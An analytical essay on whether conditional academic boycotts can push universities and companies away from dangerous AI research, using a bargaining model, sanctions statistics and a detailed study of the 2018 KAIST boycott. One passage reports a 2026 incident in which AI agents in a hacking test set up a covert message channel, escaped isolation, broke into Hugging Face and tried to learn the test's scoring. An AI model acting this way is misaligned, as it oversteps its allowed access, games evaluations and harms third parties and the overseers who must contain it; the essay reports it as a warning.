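# Can conditional academic boycotts steer institutions away from dangerous AI research?

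## What is a conditional academic boycott?

A conditional academic boycott is a collective refusal by researchers to work with an institution until it meets a stated demand. For example, AI researchers in 30 countries declared in the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) that they would not work with that South Korean university until its president gave assurances that a new research centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. A full description of a boycott includes who is refusing, what they refuse to do, which institution, company or government they want to influence (the target), and what the target must do for the boycott to end (the demand).

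A British labour dispute, unrelated to dangerous research, provides an unusually complete example of a conditional boycott. The University and College Union (UCU, 2025) announced a boycott of Brunel University London over job cuts. It asked its members and academics abroad not to apply for jobs at Brunel, speak at or organise conferences there, accept visiting posts, contribute to its journals or examine its taught courses. The union said it would end the boycott if Brunel withdrew the threat of compulsory redundancies, provided transparent financial information, entered conciliation talks and reinstated staff it had already dismissed against their will.

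*Academic Boycotts*, a paper by David Rodin and Michael Yudkin in the Journal of Political Philosophy, describes a boycott as the systematic withholding of normal professional relations from academics to achieve some goal, typically punishment or a change in behaviour or policy. It concludes that there is a strong moral presumption against such boycotts, though sufficiently weighty circumstances can defeat it. A conditional boycott is narrower, because its goal must be change and its organisers must specify which change they want.

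### What researchers can refuse

The longest list of possible refusals comes from the campaign against apartheid, during which academics and institutions abroad shunned South African scholars from the early 1960s until the early 1990s. Lancaster and Haricombe, in *The Academic Boycott of South Africa* (1995), identify eight forms:

- **Travel:** scholars refuse to visit the country or to invite its academics abroad.
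- **Publishing:** journals and publishers refuse manuscripts.
- **Collaboration:** scholars abroad refuse to do joint work.
- **Access to information:** publishers refuse to supply books, software and the like.
- **Conferences:** organisers bar participants.
- **Access to institutions:** universities abroad turn academics away.
- **Recognition of degrees:** institutions abroad refuse to accept qualifications.
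- **Examining theses:** scholars refuse to act as external examiners.

A researcher acting alone can decline a trip, a joint project or a thesis, but most of the other refusals need a publisher, a conference committee or a university to act. Lancaster and Haricombe describe boycotts at personal, institutional and national levels. Trinity College, Dublin, forbade its faculty to collaborate with South Africans and threatened those who disobeyed with censure or dismissal. Japan and India were among the countries that routinely denied South Africans visas. In such cases individual researchers hardly have a choice, and the action looks more like a sanction than a boycott.

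The list leaves out refusing to apply for jobs, which comes first on UCU's list, and refusing to referee papers, which matters a lot in a field that publishes through large conferences.

### How a boycott differs from related actions

A boycott goes further than an open letter because its participants withhold collaboration from an institution that refuses their demands. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many boycotts begin with a letter. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories mainly asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace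 the frontier of automated AI development". The government could refuse that request without losing any collaborators.

In a strike, employees withhold labour from their own employer, whereas an academic boycott mostly recruits outsiders. Both happened at Goldsmiths, University of London, in 2024. Staff were already refusing to mark students' work when UCU (2024) called on academics elsewhere to stop giving lectures there and to turn down visiting posts. The union's branch at another university, UCU Leicester, says a boycott is for colleagues outside the institution, who avoid dealings that might build its reputation. The two can overlap, because strikers sometimes ask outside speakers to stay away from campus too, as the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) pointed out in a 2006 report, *On Academic Boycotts*.

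Governments impose sanctions and can punish people who break them, while *Academic boycott as international solidarity* describes boycotts as most often grassroots protests. A dispute in March 2026 over NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, involved both. According to Caixin Global (2026), the foundation that runs the conference released a handbook on 23 March that tied paper submissions to compliance with US sanctions. Two days later, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to submit no papers and withhold their academic services. Some people outside China joined in. The Transmitter reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, publicly refused to referee for the conference. On 27 March, the organisers reversed the policy, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported.

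NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to restrict participation beyond what the law required. If that account is right, the organisers would probably have corrected the text anyway, and the boycott may only have sped up the correction, even though it looked like a very quick win.

Divestment withdraws money without restricting scholarly contact. Norway, for example, excluded the Hanwha conglomerate from its state pension fund because Hanwha helped to produce cluster munitions. Hanwha's defence arm was KAIST's partner in the new centre. In the South African case, the AAUP chose divestment over an academic boycott because it wanted to keep scholars in communication. In 1985 its annual meeting urged universities not to hold securities in banks that lent to the South African government. The association reasoned that economic pressure acts on the regime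 responsible, while an academic boycott directly restricts the exchange of ideas.

A boycott also differs from a moratorium on one's own work, because it tries to change what somebody else does. OpenAI did something like a moratorium in the summer of 2026, when it delayed some of its own training runs after a security incident (described below).

### Conditions, punishment and the people in between

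A punitive boycott expresses condemnation or imposes a penalty, and may have no stated end. A boycott with conditional wording can still be punitive. In April 2002 the neuroscientist Steven Rose and colleagues published a letter calling for a moratorium on funding Israeli science "unless and until" Israel abided by UN resolutions and opened serious peace negotiations. Rose later said he had never assumed that the boycott as such would change Israeli policy. Gray concluded in *Boycott Rebound* that the "unless and until" therefore meant nothing.

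I think that inference is too quick, and it is worth seeing why.

An organiser can think a target will never meet a demand and still intend to lift the boycott if it does. The problem with the 2002 letter was instead that Israeli laboratories stood to lose funding but could not open peace negotiations, so for them the condition worked much like a penalty.

Boycotts also differ in whether they target institutions or people. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the head of a Ukrainian young scientists' council asked publishers to remove Russian scientists from journal editorial boards. This kind of boycott excludes people for their nationality, whatever they have done or think. Daily Nous' *Should there be an academic boycott of Russia* reports that the journal Nature opposed a boycott of Russian research.

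Some campaigns try to soften a boycott by sparing dissenters. Opponents of apartheid proposed a "selective boycott", which would support South African organisations that opposed the system and shun those that practised it. Critics replied that this was hard to carry out and made political views a test of who could publish or attend a meeting. The AAUP raised the same objection in 2006, when it opposed all academic boycotts.

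The association has since changed its position. The AAUP's *Statement on Academic Boycotts* (2024) accepts that boycotts can be legitimate, but rules out political tests and the targeting of individual scholars for ordinary academic work. It also says boycotts should target only universities that themselves violate academic freedom or the rights on which it depends. Read literally, this excludes boycotts over dangerous research, since a university can build autonomous weapons without violating any professor's academic freedom.

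### What counts as dangerous AI research

One of the three kinds of work that matter here is research on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The KAIST signatories feared that such weapons would let wars be fought faster and on a larger scale than ever before, and that terrorists and despots would use them against civilians. They objected to weapons without meaningful human control, not to all military AI.

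Another is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Two of the KAIST signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote a recent warning about it, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a feedback loop: AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. It cites Anthropic figures showing that AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work on their own in March 2026, with people supervising only from a distance, and 26% by August.

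Whether the loop would speed up or fade depends partly on the returns to research effort, r. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growing workforce more than offsets this difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Both assumptions are uncertain, because the estimates rest on limited data and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold progress back. Chan and colleagues worry that acceleration on this scale would outrun society's ability to adapt, weaken human oversight and concentrate power.

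The remaining kind is training or testing models that their developers cannot reliably contain. In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been running a hacking test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, found they could leave each other messages through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

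METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, took no fee for the work, although OpenAI supplied free computing credits and could redact non-public information. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is also unflattering to the company. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

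Experts disagree about what the break-in shows, and their disagreement affects what a boycott should demand. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the break-in, and that talk of autonomous models lets the company escape responsibility. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist interviewed by Scientific American, considers the testing itself normal but thinks models have become capable enough for a failed test to do real damage. If Khlaaf is right, the obvious demand is competent isolation and accountability, while someone more worried about the models themselves might demand a halt to training.

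Opinion on automated AI research is also divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier AI companies. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews predate the advances of 2026. Still, this difference could make it harder to recruit for an academic boycott, because academics may be the less worried group.

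### Targets differ in kind

A university that researchers boycott can often make the disputed decision itself, as KAIST could. A conference can too. NeurIPS wrote its own submission policy, and it needs papers and reviews from the people who threatened to withhold them.

States are harder to influence through an academic boycott. Foreign scholars shunned South African universities to change the South African government's policy, and opponents argued that the government would not even notice. According to the AAUP's 2006 report, an academic boycott is usually "at least once removed from the real target".

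A company makes its own research decisions, as a university does, but it has no degrees that boycotters could refuse to recognise and no theses they could refuse to examine. Researchers can still refuse joint projects, visits and invitations to speak. But they may struggle to find out what they are objecting to, since companies use their newest systems internally first and, as Chan and colleagues warn, could automate much of their research without anyone outside seeing it.

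## How could a refusal to collaborate change an institution's decision?

A boycott can deprive an institution of research input or damage its reputation. It can also give the institution's leaders a reason to reconsider the project, or strengthen the people inside who already oppose it. These four routes require rather different things of the boycotters.

### Four routes

A refusal to collaborate puts pressure on an institution most directly by depriving it of outside researchers' help. A university whose partners refuse to work with it has fewer co-authors, visitors and thesis examiners, and perhaps weaker applicants for its jobs. The harm depends on whether it can find substitutes. A conference that loses a third of its referees is in crisis within weeks, but a few cancelled visits might barely affect a weapons laboratory with its own staff and a corporate sponsor.

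Research on consumer boycotts suggests that reputation often matters more than direct losses. The management scholar Brayden King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy media coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, describe a boycott of Heinz's tuna because its fishing equipment killed dolphins. The organisers wanted the public to associate Heinz, which presented itself as caring, with the slaughter of dolphins. They did not expect to hurt its revenue.

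Investors seem to notice boycotts of companies. *Boycotts and the bottom line* (Kellogg School, 2011) reports that the share prices of boycotted companies fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) reports that celebrity endorsements brought more coverage. According to BYU, King and Sarah Soule expected larger protests against companies to do more damage to share prices, but their separate study found no such effect. If academic boycotts work similarly, a few famous signatories could do a lot of damage to a university's reputation, but depriving it of research input takes many signatories.

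An institution can also learn from a refusal. A university president may approve a research centre based on its sponsor's description and learn only from the boycott that specialists consider the work dangerous. Because boycotters give something up by refusing, a boycott is better evidence of their conviction than a signature on a petition. The NeurIPS reversal may be an example, if the organisers really had published a rule they never intended. But boycotts probably don't often work this way. King told Kellogg Insight (*How Do Activists Create Change?*, 2015) that activism does not often change how decision makers think about an issue and mainly changes which issues people discuss.

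Supporting critics inside an institution works more slowly. King, McDonnell and Soule followed 300 large US companies and found that activism often led them to set up a committee on social responsibility or publish a regular report on it. Although these may begin as gestures, a company needs people with relevant expertise to write a long report and sometimes hires former activists to do it, which gives it staff who want it to keep its commitments. For years, Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After protests on university campuses in the late 1990s, it adopted a code of conduct for the factories and began auditing them, and in 2001 it created a corporate responsibility committee.

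Outside pressure can also unite insiders against it. Pape (1997) argues in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* that nationalism makes societies willing to endure considerable hardship rather than give in to foreigners. A professor who dislikes a military project might likewise defend it once outsiders tell the university what to research.

### A simple bargaining model

The costs on each side can be put into a small model. Suppose an institution faces a threatened boycott over one project, and its leaders can either refuse the demand or give up the project. Four quantities matter:

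- V is the project's value to the institution.
- L is the institution's loss if the boycott goes ahead.
- p is the chance that the boycott goes ahead if the institution refuses.
- r is the chance that conceding ends the boycott.

V and L need a common unit, such as millions of pounds, which means putting a price on reputation.

If the institution refuses, its expected cost is pL. If it concedes, it loses V for certain, and there is still a chance of 1 − r that the concession fails to end the threat. The expected cost of conceding is therefore V + (1 − r)pL. Conceding is cheaper when

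V + (1 − r)pL < pL, which simplifies to rpL > V.

If L = 10, p = 0.6 and r = 0.9, the institution loses 6 on average by refusing to concede and V + 0.6 by conceding, so it gives up the project only if the project is worth less than 5.4. It would drop a project worth 4 but keep one worth 7, even though it would lose 10 if the boycott happened.

Because the limit is a product, a low value for any one factor can weaken an otherwise strong threat. If the boycotters disagree about what would satisfy them and r falls to 0.3, the limit drops from 5.4 to 1.8, even though the boycott would harm the institution just as much. If the boycott is purely punitive, so that nothing the institution does will end it, r is zero and the institution has no reason in this model to concede anything.

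Lost research input and lost reputation both affect the decision through L. New information instead lowers the leaders' own estimate of V. Critics inside the institution might also lower that estimate, or they might gain enough influence that the people who valued the project most no longer make the decision.

The model leaves out precedent. A university that gives way once may expect more campaigns. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) describes governments' similar fear that conceding now will weaken them in later disputes. If leaders put the harm from setting a precedent at 2, the most valuable project they would give up is worth 3.4 rather than 5.4.

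### The cheaper concession

Institutions usually have another option: promising something that satisfies many of the boycotters but leaves the project intact. Let k be the institution's loss from making the promise, in embarrassment and reduced flexibility, and let s be the chance that the promise ends the boycott. The expected loss from this option is k + (1 − s)pL.

Suppose k is 0.5 and s is 0.7, so that the promise works less reliably than giving up the project. The institution then loses 0.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.3 by promising, 6 by refusing, and V + 0.6 by giving up the project. It loses least by promising if the project is worth more than 1.7. The institution with a project worth 4, which would have dropped it when the only alternative was refusal, now makes a promise and continues the project.

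This is why a promise is the most likely concession, though it need not be dishonest. KAIST's president answered the 2018 letter with the assurance its signatories had asked for, and a public assurance can constrain what an institution does later. But a promise appeals to the institution partly because it gives up so little by making one, and the promise works only if the boycotters accept it. If they could see that the project was unchanged, s might fall to 0.1. The institution would then lose 5.9 by promising, and would do better to give up any project worth less than 5.3.

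Governments have responded to outside pressure by promising to stop an activity and then continuing it. In 1976 Taiwan, under US pressure, promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel. An influential study counted the case as a success for sanctions, but according to Pape the reprocessing continued.

Companies can also change the subject, which is even easier. McDonnell and King counted press releases about good works from 221 boycott targets. The average rose from 2.42 in the six months before the boycott was announced to 3.37 in the six months after, and none of the later releases mentioned the boycott. In the model's terms, the companies were trying to reduce L without changing V. Burger King did something similar in 1990, when a Christian group boycotted it for sponsoring television programmes the group considered indecent. After two months, King reports, the company bought newspaper advertisements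 declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". Toyota, by contrast, promised to spend more with minority businesses and quickly withdrew a commercial that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition had condemned as racist, though a single commercial is easy to give up.

### Why threats may succeed more often than boycotts

An institution that would rather concede than suffer a boycott has good reason to concede before the boycott starts. In the worked example, institutions with projects worth less than 5.4 concede when threatened. The boycotts that take place are therefore against the institutions with the most to lose from conceding. Anyone who studies only those boycotts will underestimate what the threat achieved, a problem political scientists call a selection effect.

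Drezner explains that if both sides had full information, acted rationally and could divide the disputed issue however they liked, every threat of sanctions would succeed and none would need to be carried out. In practice, threats can fail because the target doubts that the other side will follow through, the dispute allows no compromise, or neither side trusts the other to keep a bargain.

Doubt about the threat also explains why some targets yield just after a boycott begins. Once the boycott is certain, p rises from 0.6 to 1. If most of the loss has yet to occur, the limit rises to nearly 9, and an institution with a project worth 7 yields. Something like this happened in environmental disputes between the United States and other countries, where many targets yielded within days of the sanctions.

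Drezner tested the selection effect on 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade, labour standards or the environment. A case counted as a success only if the target carried out significant changes. The success rate was 66.7% when the dispute ended at the threat stage and 41.7% when sanctions followed. The difference was largest for labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded but none of the seven cases where sanctions followed did. For trade, chance could plausibly explain the difference.

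This comparison overstates how well threats worked. US officials in these disputes normally threatened sanctions before imposing them, so the 60 cases that reached sanctions were also failed threats. When those are included, threats alone succeeded in 90 of 195 cases (46%), not far above the success rate of the sanctions that followed.

Threats account for a smaller share of successes in a dataset larger than Drezner's. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, present the TIES dataset, which covers 1,412 cases, including 567 threats that never led to sanctions. Counting negotiated settlements as successes, they found 576, with 262 (about 45%) at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began. In Drezner's cases, almost four-fifths of the successes came at the threat stage. So a record of only the boycotts carried out will miss many successes,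 but it would be a mistake to credit threats with nearly all of them.

The record is probably even less complete for academic boycotts, because a professor can privately warn a dean and get a project changed without historians ever learning of it. Private warnings that fail also go unrecorded, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the known cases suggest.

### How often pressure succeeds

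The best-known count of sanctions, the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, covers 115 cases. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed to that result. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five.

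The table sets these counts beside others, including two samples of company boycotts that King and colleagues drew up.

| Source | Cases | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115 sanctions cases, 1914–1990 | Combined score of at least 9 out of 16 | 34% |
| Pape | The same 115 | A significant concession that nothing else explains better | 4% |
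| Drezner | 195 US threats and sanctions | Significant changes, carried out | 59% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | Target gave way at least partly | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues | The same 1,412 | Target gave way, or the sides negotiated a settlement | 41% |
| Kellogg School | 133 company boycotts, 1990–2005 | Company made a concession | About 25% |
| Kellogg Insight | 210 company boycotts, 1993–2009 | Company gave in to the demands | About 22% |

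Most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. Pape attributed 18 of the 40 supposed successes to military force, including coups and assassinations. White rule in Rhodesia, for instance, ended after 14 years of sanctions, but Pape credits the guerrilla war. In eight other cases the target made no meaningful concession, six more were not economic sanctions, and the evidence on three was unclear. These objections are serious, but Pape looked for errors only among the successes, so the recount could only lower the success rate. It also excludes trade disputes, which supply many of the cases in the datasets with higher success rates.

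Elliott and Pape continued the argument in the same journal. David Baldwin, a political scientist, later suggested that the two sides of the wider debate were talking about different things. Governments sometimes impose sanctions with little hope of changing anything. An overview in Cato Unbound cites Ronald Reagan's symbolic measures after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. These may have satisfied public outrage, but the overview's scale would not count that as success. A boycott that researchers join mainly to avoid complicity would likewise lower a success rate without having failed at what its participants wanted.

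The TIES rates depend heavily on 388 cases that were still running or whose outcome the researchers could not establish. The table counts these cases as failures. Leaving them out raises the two rates to 37.5% and 56.3%.

King cites several studies, including the one from 2008, for the estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts of companies win some kind of concession. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because the researchers found their boycotts in national newspapers, and McDonnell and King think that companies probably ignored the many boycotts that got little or no coverage. The rate may also have fallen since those studies. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that, with so many campaigns competing for attention, companies might do better to "wait it out".

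### From states and companies to universities

None of these figures is a good estimate of how often an academic boycott would work. Sanctions can damage a whole economy, and the size of the damage matters. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, tested 18 possible influences on success in every combination. Only heavy costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions were reliably associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions. Few academic boycotts could impose costs on that scale.

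An academic boycott also depends on volunteers, which makes p harder for a university to judge and probably lower. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* reports that threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when there was less uncertainty and when the governments making them would suffer more politically at home for backing down. Researchers who sign a public pledge risk some of their standing, but no electorate will punish them for quietly resuming a collaboration.

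Wide participation might partly make up for this. In the TIES data, sanctions by several countries succeeded in 51% of cases with a known outcome, compared with 31% for sanctions by a single country. But coalitions may be easier to assemble when the cause is already strong, so the difference may not all be due to the coalition.

Academic boycotters have some advantages over consumer boycotters and governments that impose sanctions. A public university has no share price to protect, but its reputation depends largely on the opinion of other academics, who are the people refusing to work with it, whereas a food company can lose the respect of activists and keep its customers. A university can also close or redirect one research centre much more easily than a government can surrender territory. But a modest demand doesn't guarantee success. In Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's count, sanctions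 aimed at modest policy changes succeeded 33% of the time, about the same rate as sanctions with other goals.

Threats are also harder to distinguish from boycotts in academia. A government can threaten sanctions privately, but academics usually make their threat in an open letter, which may damage the university's reputation as soon as it appears. Conceding cannot undo that damage, so only the part of L still to come gives the university a reason to concede.

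## What did the 2018 boycott of KAIST achieve?

Within about a day, the boycott's organisers got the public promise they had demanded. There is much less evidence that they changed KAIST's research. The university kept the new centre open and announced no change to its projects, and nobody seems to have published a check on whether it kept the promise.

### How the dispute unfolded

KAIST and Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, opened their Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2018. *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018), a Korea Times report, described the partners as "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part. A Hanwha official said the company hoped to finish four tasks by the end of the year: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine,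 an aviation training system and software for tracking objects.

The same report mentioned AI-based missiles and armed quadcopters, but only as examples of autonomous weapons in general, and neither was on the official's list. Later coverage confused these examples with the items on the list. In *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, Meyer (2018) wrote in Fortune that, according to local news, the project aimed to create software for such missiles and quadcopters by the end of 2018.

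Critics tried private letters first. On 5 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), which wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, copying KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, to ask about reports that the centre intended to develop fully autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, also wrote to Shin. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believed that neither letter received a reply (quoted in Hsu, *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*). After waiting two weeks, Walsh proposed a boycott and began collecting signatures.

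Walsh announced the boycott on 4 April with more than 50 signatories, including Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. None was from a South Korean institution. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces their letter, in which they pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until Shin ruled out autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" at the centre.

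KAIST responded within hours, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. It may have made its first denial to a journalist. Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) reports that KAIST denied any such intention after the magazine contacted it about the letter.

The signatories took a few days to accept KAIST's answer. Noel Sharkey, one of the first to sign, said they needed time to discuss KAIST's relationship with Hanwha, MyJoyOnline reported. They called off the boycott on 9 April, the day UN talks on autonomous weapons resumed in Geneva, although KAIST was still working with Hanwha.

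### What KAIST promised

Shin said that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He added that it would do no research contrary to human dignity, including research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Shin thus conceded everything the letter demanded and slightly more, because he spoke for the whole university and the signatories had asked only about the centre.

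The boycotters had asked KAIST only for an assurance. They did not ask it to end its partnership with Hanwha, publish the contract or let anyone inspect the work, and they did not define meaningful human control. Walsh immediately saw the difficulty, telling Reuters it was unclear how anyone could keep such control over an unmanned submarine that was underwater and unable to communicate. His Gulf News article, *It’s not too late to save the world from killer robots*, called the boycott an "overnight success", though he again found control of the submarine hard to imagine.

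The submarine work may have been innocent, since the centre's task was navigation and an unarmed vessel can steer itself without choosing anything to attack. But Shin's statement did not make clear whether the submarine would carry weapons.

The wording of the promise remained a problem. In April 2023 Walsh told a UK parliamentary inquiry, in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, that "meaningful human control" was probably too difficult to define precisely. He still expected that most weapons would either clearly have it or clearly lack it. Even if he is right, a promise that relies on the phrase is weakest in the hard cases, such as a submarine out of contact.

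Shin's account of the centre was also incomplete. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018) quotes him as saying that it would develop algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. He left out the command system and the object tracking, the two projects closest to selecting targets. The university wasn't hiding them, since it included both in the list that Reuters reported, but his assurance would have been more informative if he had explained what the two projects were for.

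Finally, the signatories asked nothing of Hanwha. KAIST could develop tracking software for a human operator, and Hanwha could later fit it to a weapon that has no operator. This was a realistic worry. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, reports that Hanwha Systems' chief executive had talked at the opening about combining AI with existing "weapons systems". After the boycott began, KAIST called the company an "IT firm" in its press release.

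### Did KAIST change its plans?

One possibility is that KAIST was going to develop autonomous weapons and the boycott stopped it. Walsh seems to have believed something like this. He told Times Higher Education he had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, and in 2023 he still described the boycott as a response to KAIST's "involvement in the development of such weapons". KAIST also removed the announcement of the centre's opening from its website, but a university might do that either to hide a weapons project or because the publicity embarrassed it.

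The main evidence against this view is that KAIST described the same four projects in April that Hanwha had listed in February. Park reports that on 5 April, the day after the boycott began, KAIST said it would keep cooperating with Hanwha and would not stop its defence research. If KAIST did cancel something, nobody has publicly identified it.

Alternatively, KAIST may never have intended to build such weapons, in which case the boycott only got it to say so. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted KAIST's original announcement, which gave the centre's goal as contributing to "research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence". That wording is vague but much milder than the newspaper's phrase about autonomous arms. Park attributes the stronger phrase to a press release from the partners, so it is unclear whether the newspaper exaggerated or the partners boasted. KAIST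 emailed its position to the signatories, and some thanked it for the clarification, according to HeraldK's *Korea’s KAIST rebuts global boycott*.

If KAIST only needed to give a clarification, it is odd that it didn't do so in March, when a short email might have prevented the dispute. It may have had something to hide, but it seems at least as likely that KAIST thought the letters were unimportant until famous researchers threatened to cut ties.

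A less flattering possibility is that KAIST gave up nothing by making the promise, because the wording was loose enough to allow whatever it wanted to do. This would be the easier concession in the bargaining model above. Shin may have sincerely opposed killer robots and also known that the promise would not interfere with any project KAIST cared about.

On the public evidence, the likeliest account combines the last two: KAIST clarified projects that it meant to continue anyway, and its promise excluded little or nothing that it had planned. This is only a tentative judgement, since the documents that would settle the matter do not seem to be public. The most useful would be the contract with Hanwha and the technical specifications for the four projects, in versions from before and after 4 April:

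- If KAIST removed a function for selecting targets from the tracking software, the boycott changed the plan.
- If the specifications had always required a person to approve each attack, or had excluded weapons altogether, the boycott clarified the plan.
- If they allowed use in weapons and neither version mentioned human control, the promise probably cost nothing at the time.

A promise that did not require KAIST to give anything up in 2018 could still have mattered later. Records showing that KAIST turned down a military contract because of Shin's statement would be good evidence that it did.

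### KAIST and Hanwha after 2018

Russell told Hsu that many signatories wanted to keep an eye on KAIST "to see if the President's declaration has meaning". If they did, they do not appear to have published any findings in English or Korean. There also seems to be no public account of what the centre's four projects produced.

Walsh did go to KAIST, where he spoke at a public forum on AI ethics on 21 June 2018 (UnBias, 2018) and joined an ethics panel in April 2019 (Times Higher Education, 2019). These visits show that relations had recovered, but they were public events, not inspections.

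*KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (Jun, 2018) reported in June 2018 that KAIST had also created an ethics subcommittee within its AI institute. This may be the boycott's most lasting internal effect, if the boycott caused it. A KAIST research group had been studying AI ethics since December 2016. The subcommittee's stated job was to study ethical questions, not to approve or block projects.

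Meanwhile, KAIST took on more military work, much of it with Hanwha companies:

- **2019:** KAIST announced that it would host a seven-year Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center. Its engineers also won a six-year defence project on groups of unmanned systems, worth 3.6 billion won.
- **2020:** Hanwha Systems agreed to three years of joint work with KAIST's Graduate School of AI. Lee, in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*, reports that the company would also favour the school's students for internships and jobs.
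- **2023:** The South Korean army moved a research centre to KAIST and gave it divisions for unmanned systems and AI, according to KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST*. Two months later Hanwha Aerospace opened a laboratory there to develop self-driving military vehicles for rough terrain, as described by Kim (2023), in *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs*.
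- **2025:** Hanwha Systems signed a defence AI agreement with KAIST and several other universities and companies, reports The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*.

KAIST has also joined Hanwha Systems and two other companies in a centre for AI and electronic warfare, which means disrupting or exploiting an enemy's radar and communications. One of the centre's aims is to secure component technology for South Korean electronic warfare weapons, according to Venture Square's *펀진, ‘AI-전자기전 특화연구센터’ 개소*.

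Hanwha Systems continued to work on command systems, one of the 2018 centre's four fields. In November 2020 it became the preferred bidder for a project to apply AI to military command, with a budget of 15 billion won over four years, according to Yang, in *Hanwha Systems Develops Korea's First Defense AI Advisor*. On 1 December 2026 it announced a contract for an AI system to help commanders assess the battlefield and plan operations, according to 류 (2026), in *한화시스템, 전장 판단 돕는 국방 특화 AI 개발…2030년까지 구축*. It is unclear whether either project drew on the centre's research.

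Shin never promised to give up defence research, so none of this shows that KAIST broke its promise. Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, an unmanned ground vehicle, illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether KAIST has kept its promise. Bahk (2026), in *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield*, reports that the company signed a mass-production contract in September 2026. The vehicle can follow a soldier and deliver supplies without a driver. Bahk also mentions a remote-controlled weapon station, which would normally leave the decision to fire with a person. Hanwha had developed the vehicle before it opened the self-driving laboratory at KAIST, and there is no public information on whether the laboratory's work went into the production model.

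The later record counts against the stronger claim that the boycott made KAIST wary of military AI or of Hanwha. Any lasting effect on research would have to come from KAIST declining to work on particular weapons, and no such refusal has become public.

### Why KAIST answered so quickly

The demand was unusually easy to meet. The signatories targeted only KAIST and wanted one thing from it, which its president, Shin, could provide in a written statement without asking the government or Hanwha to do anything. They had also said what would end the boycott, so Shin had good reason to expect that the right statement would end it.

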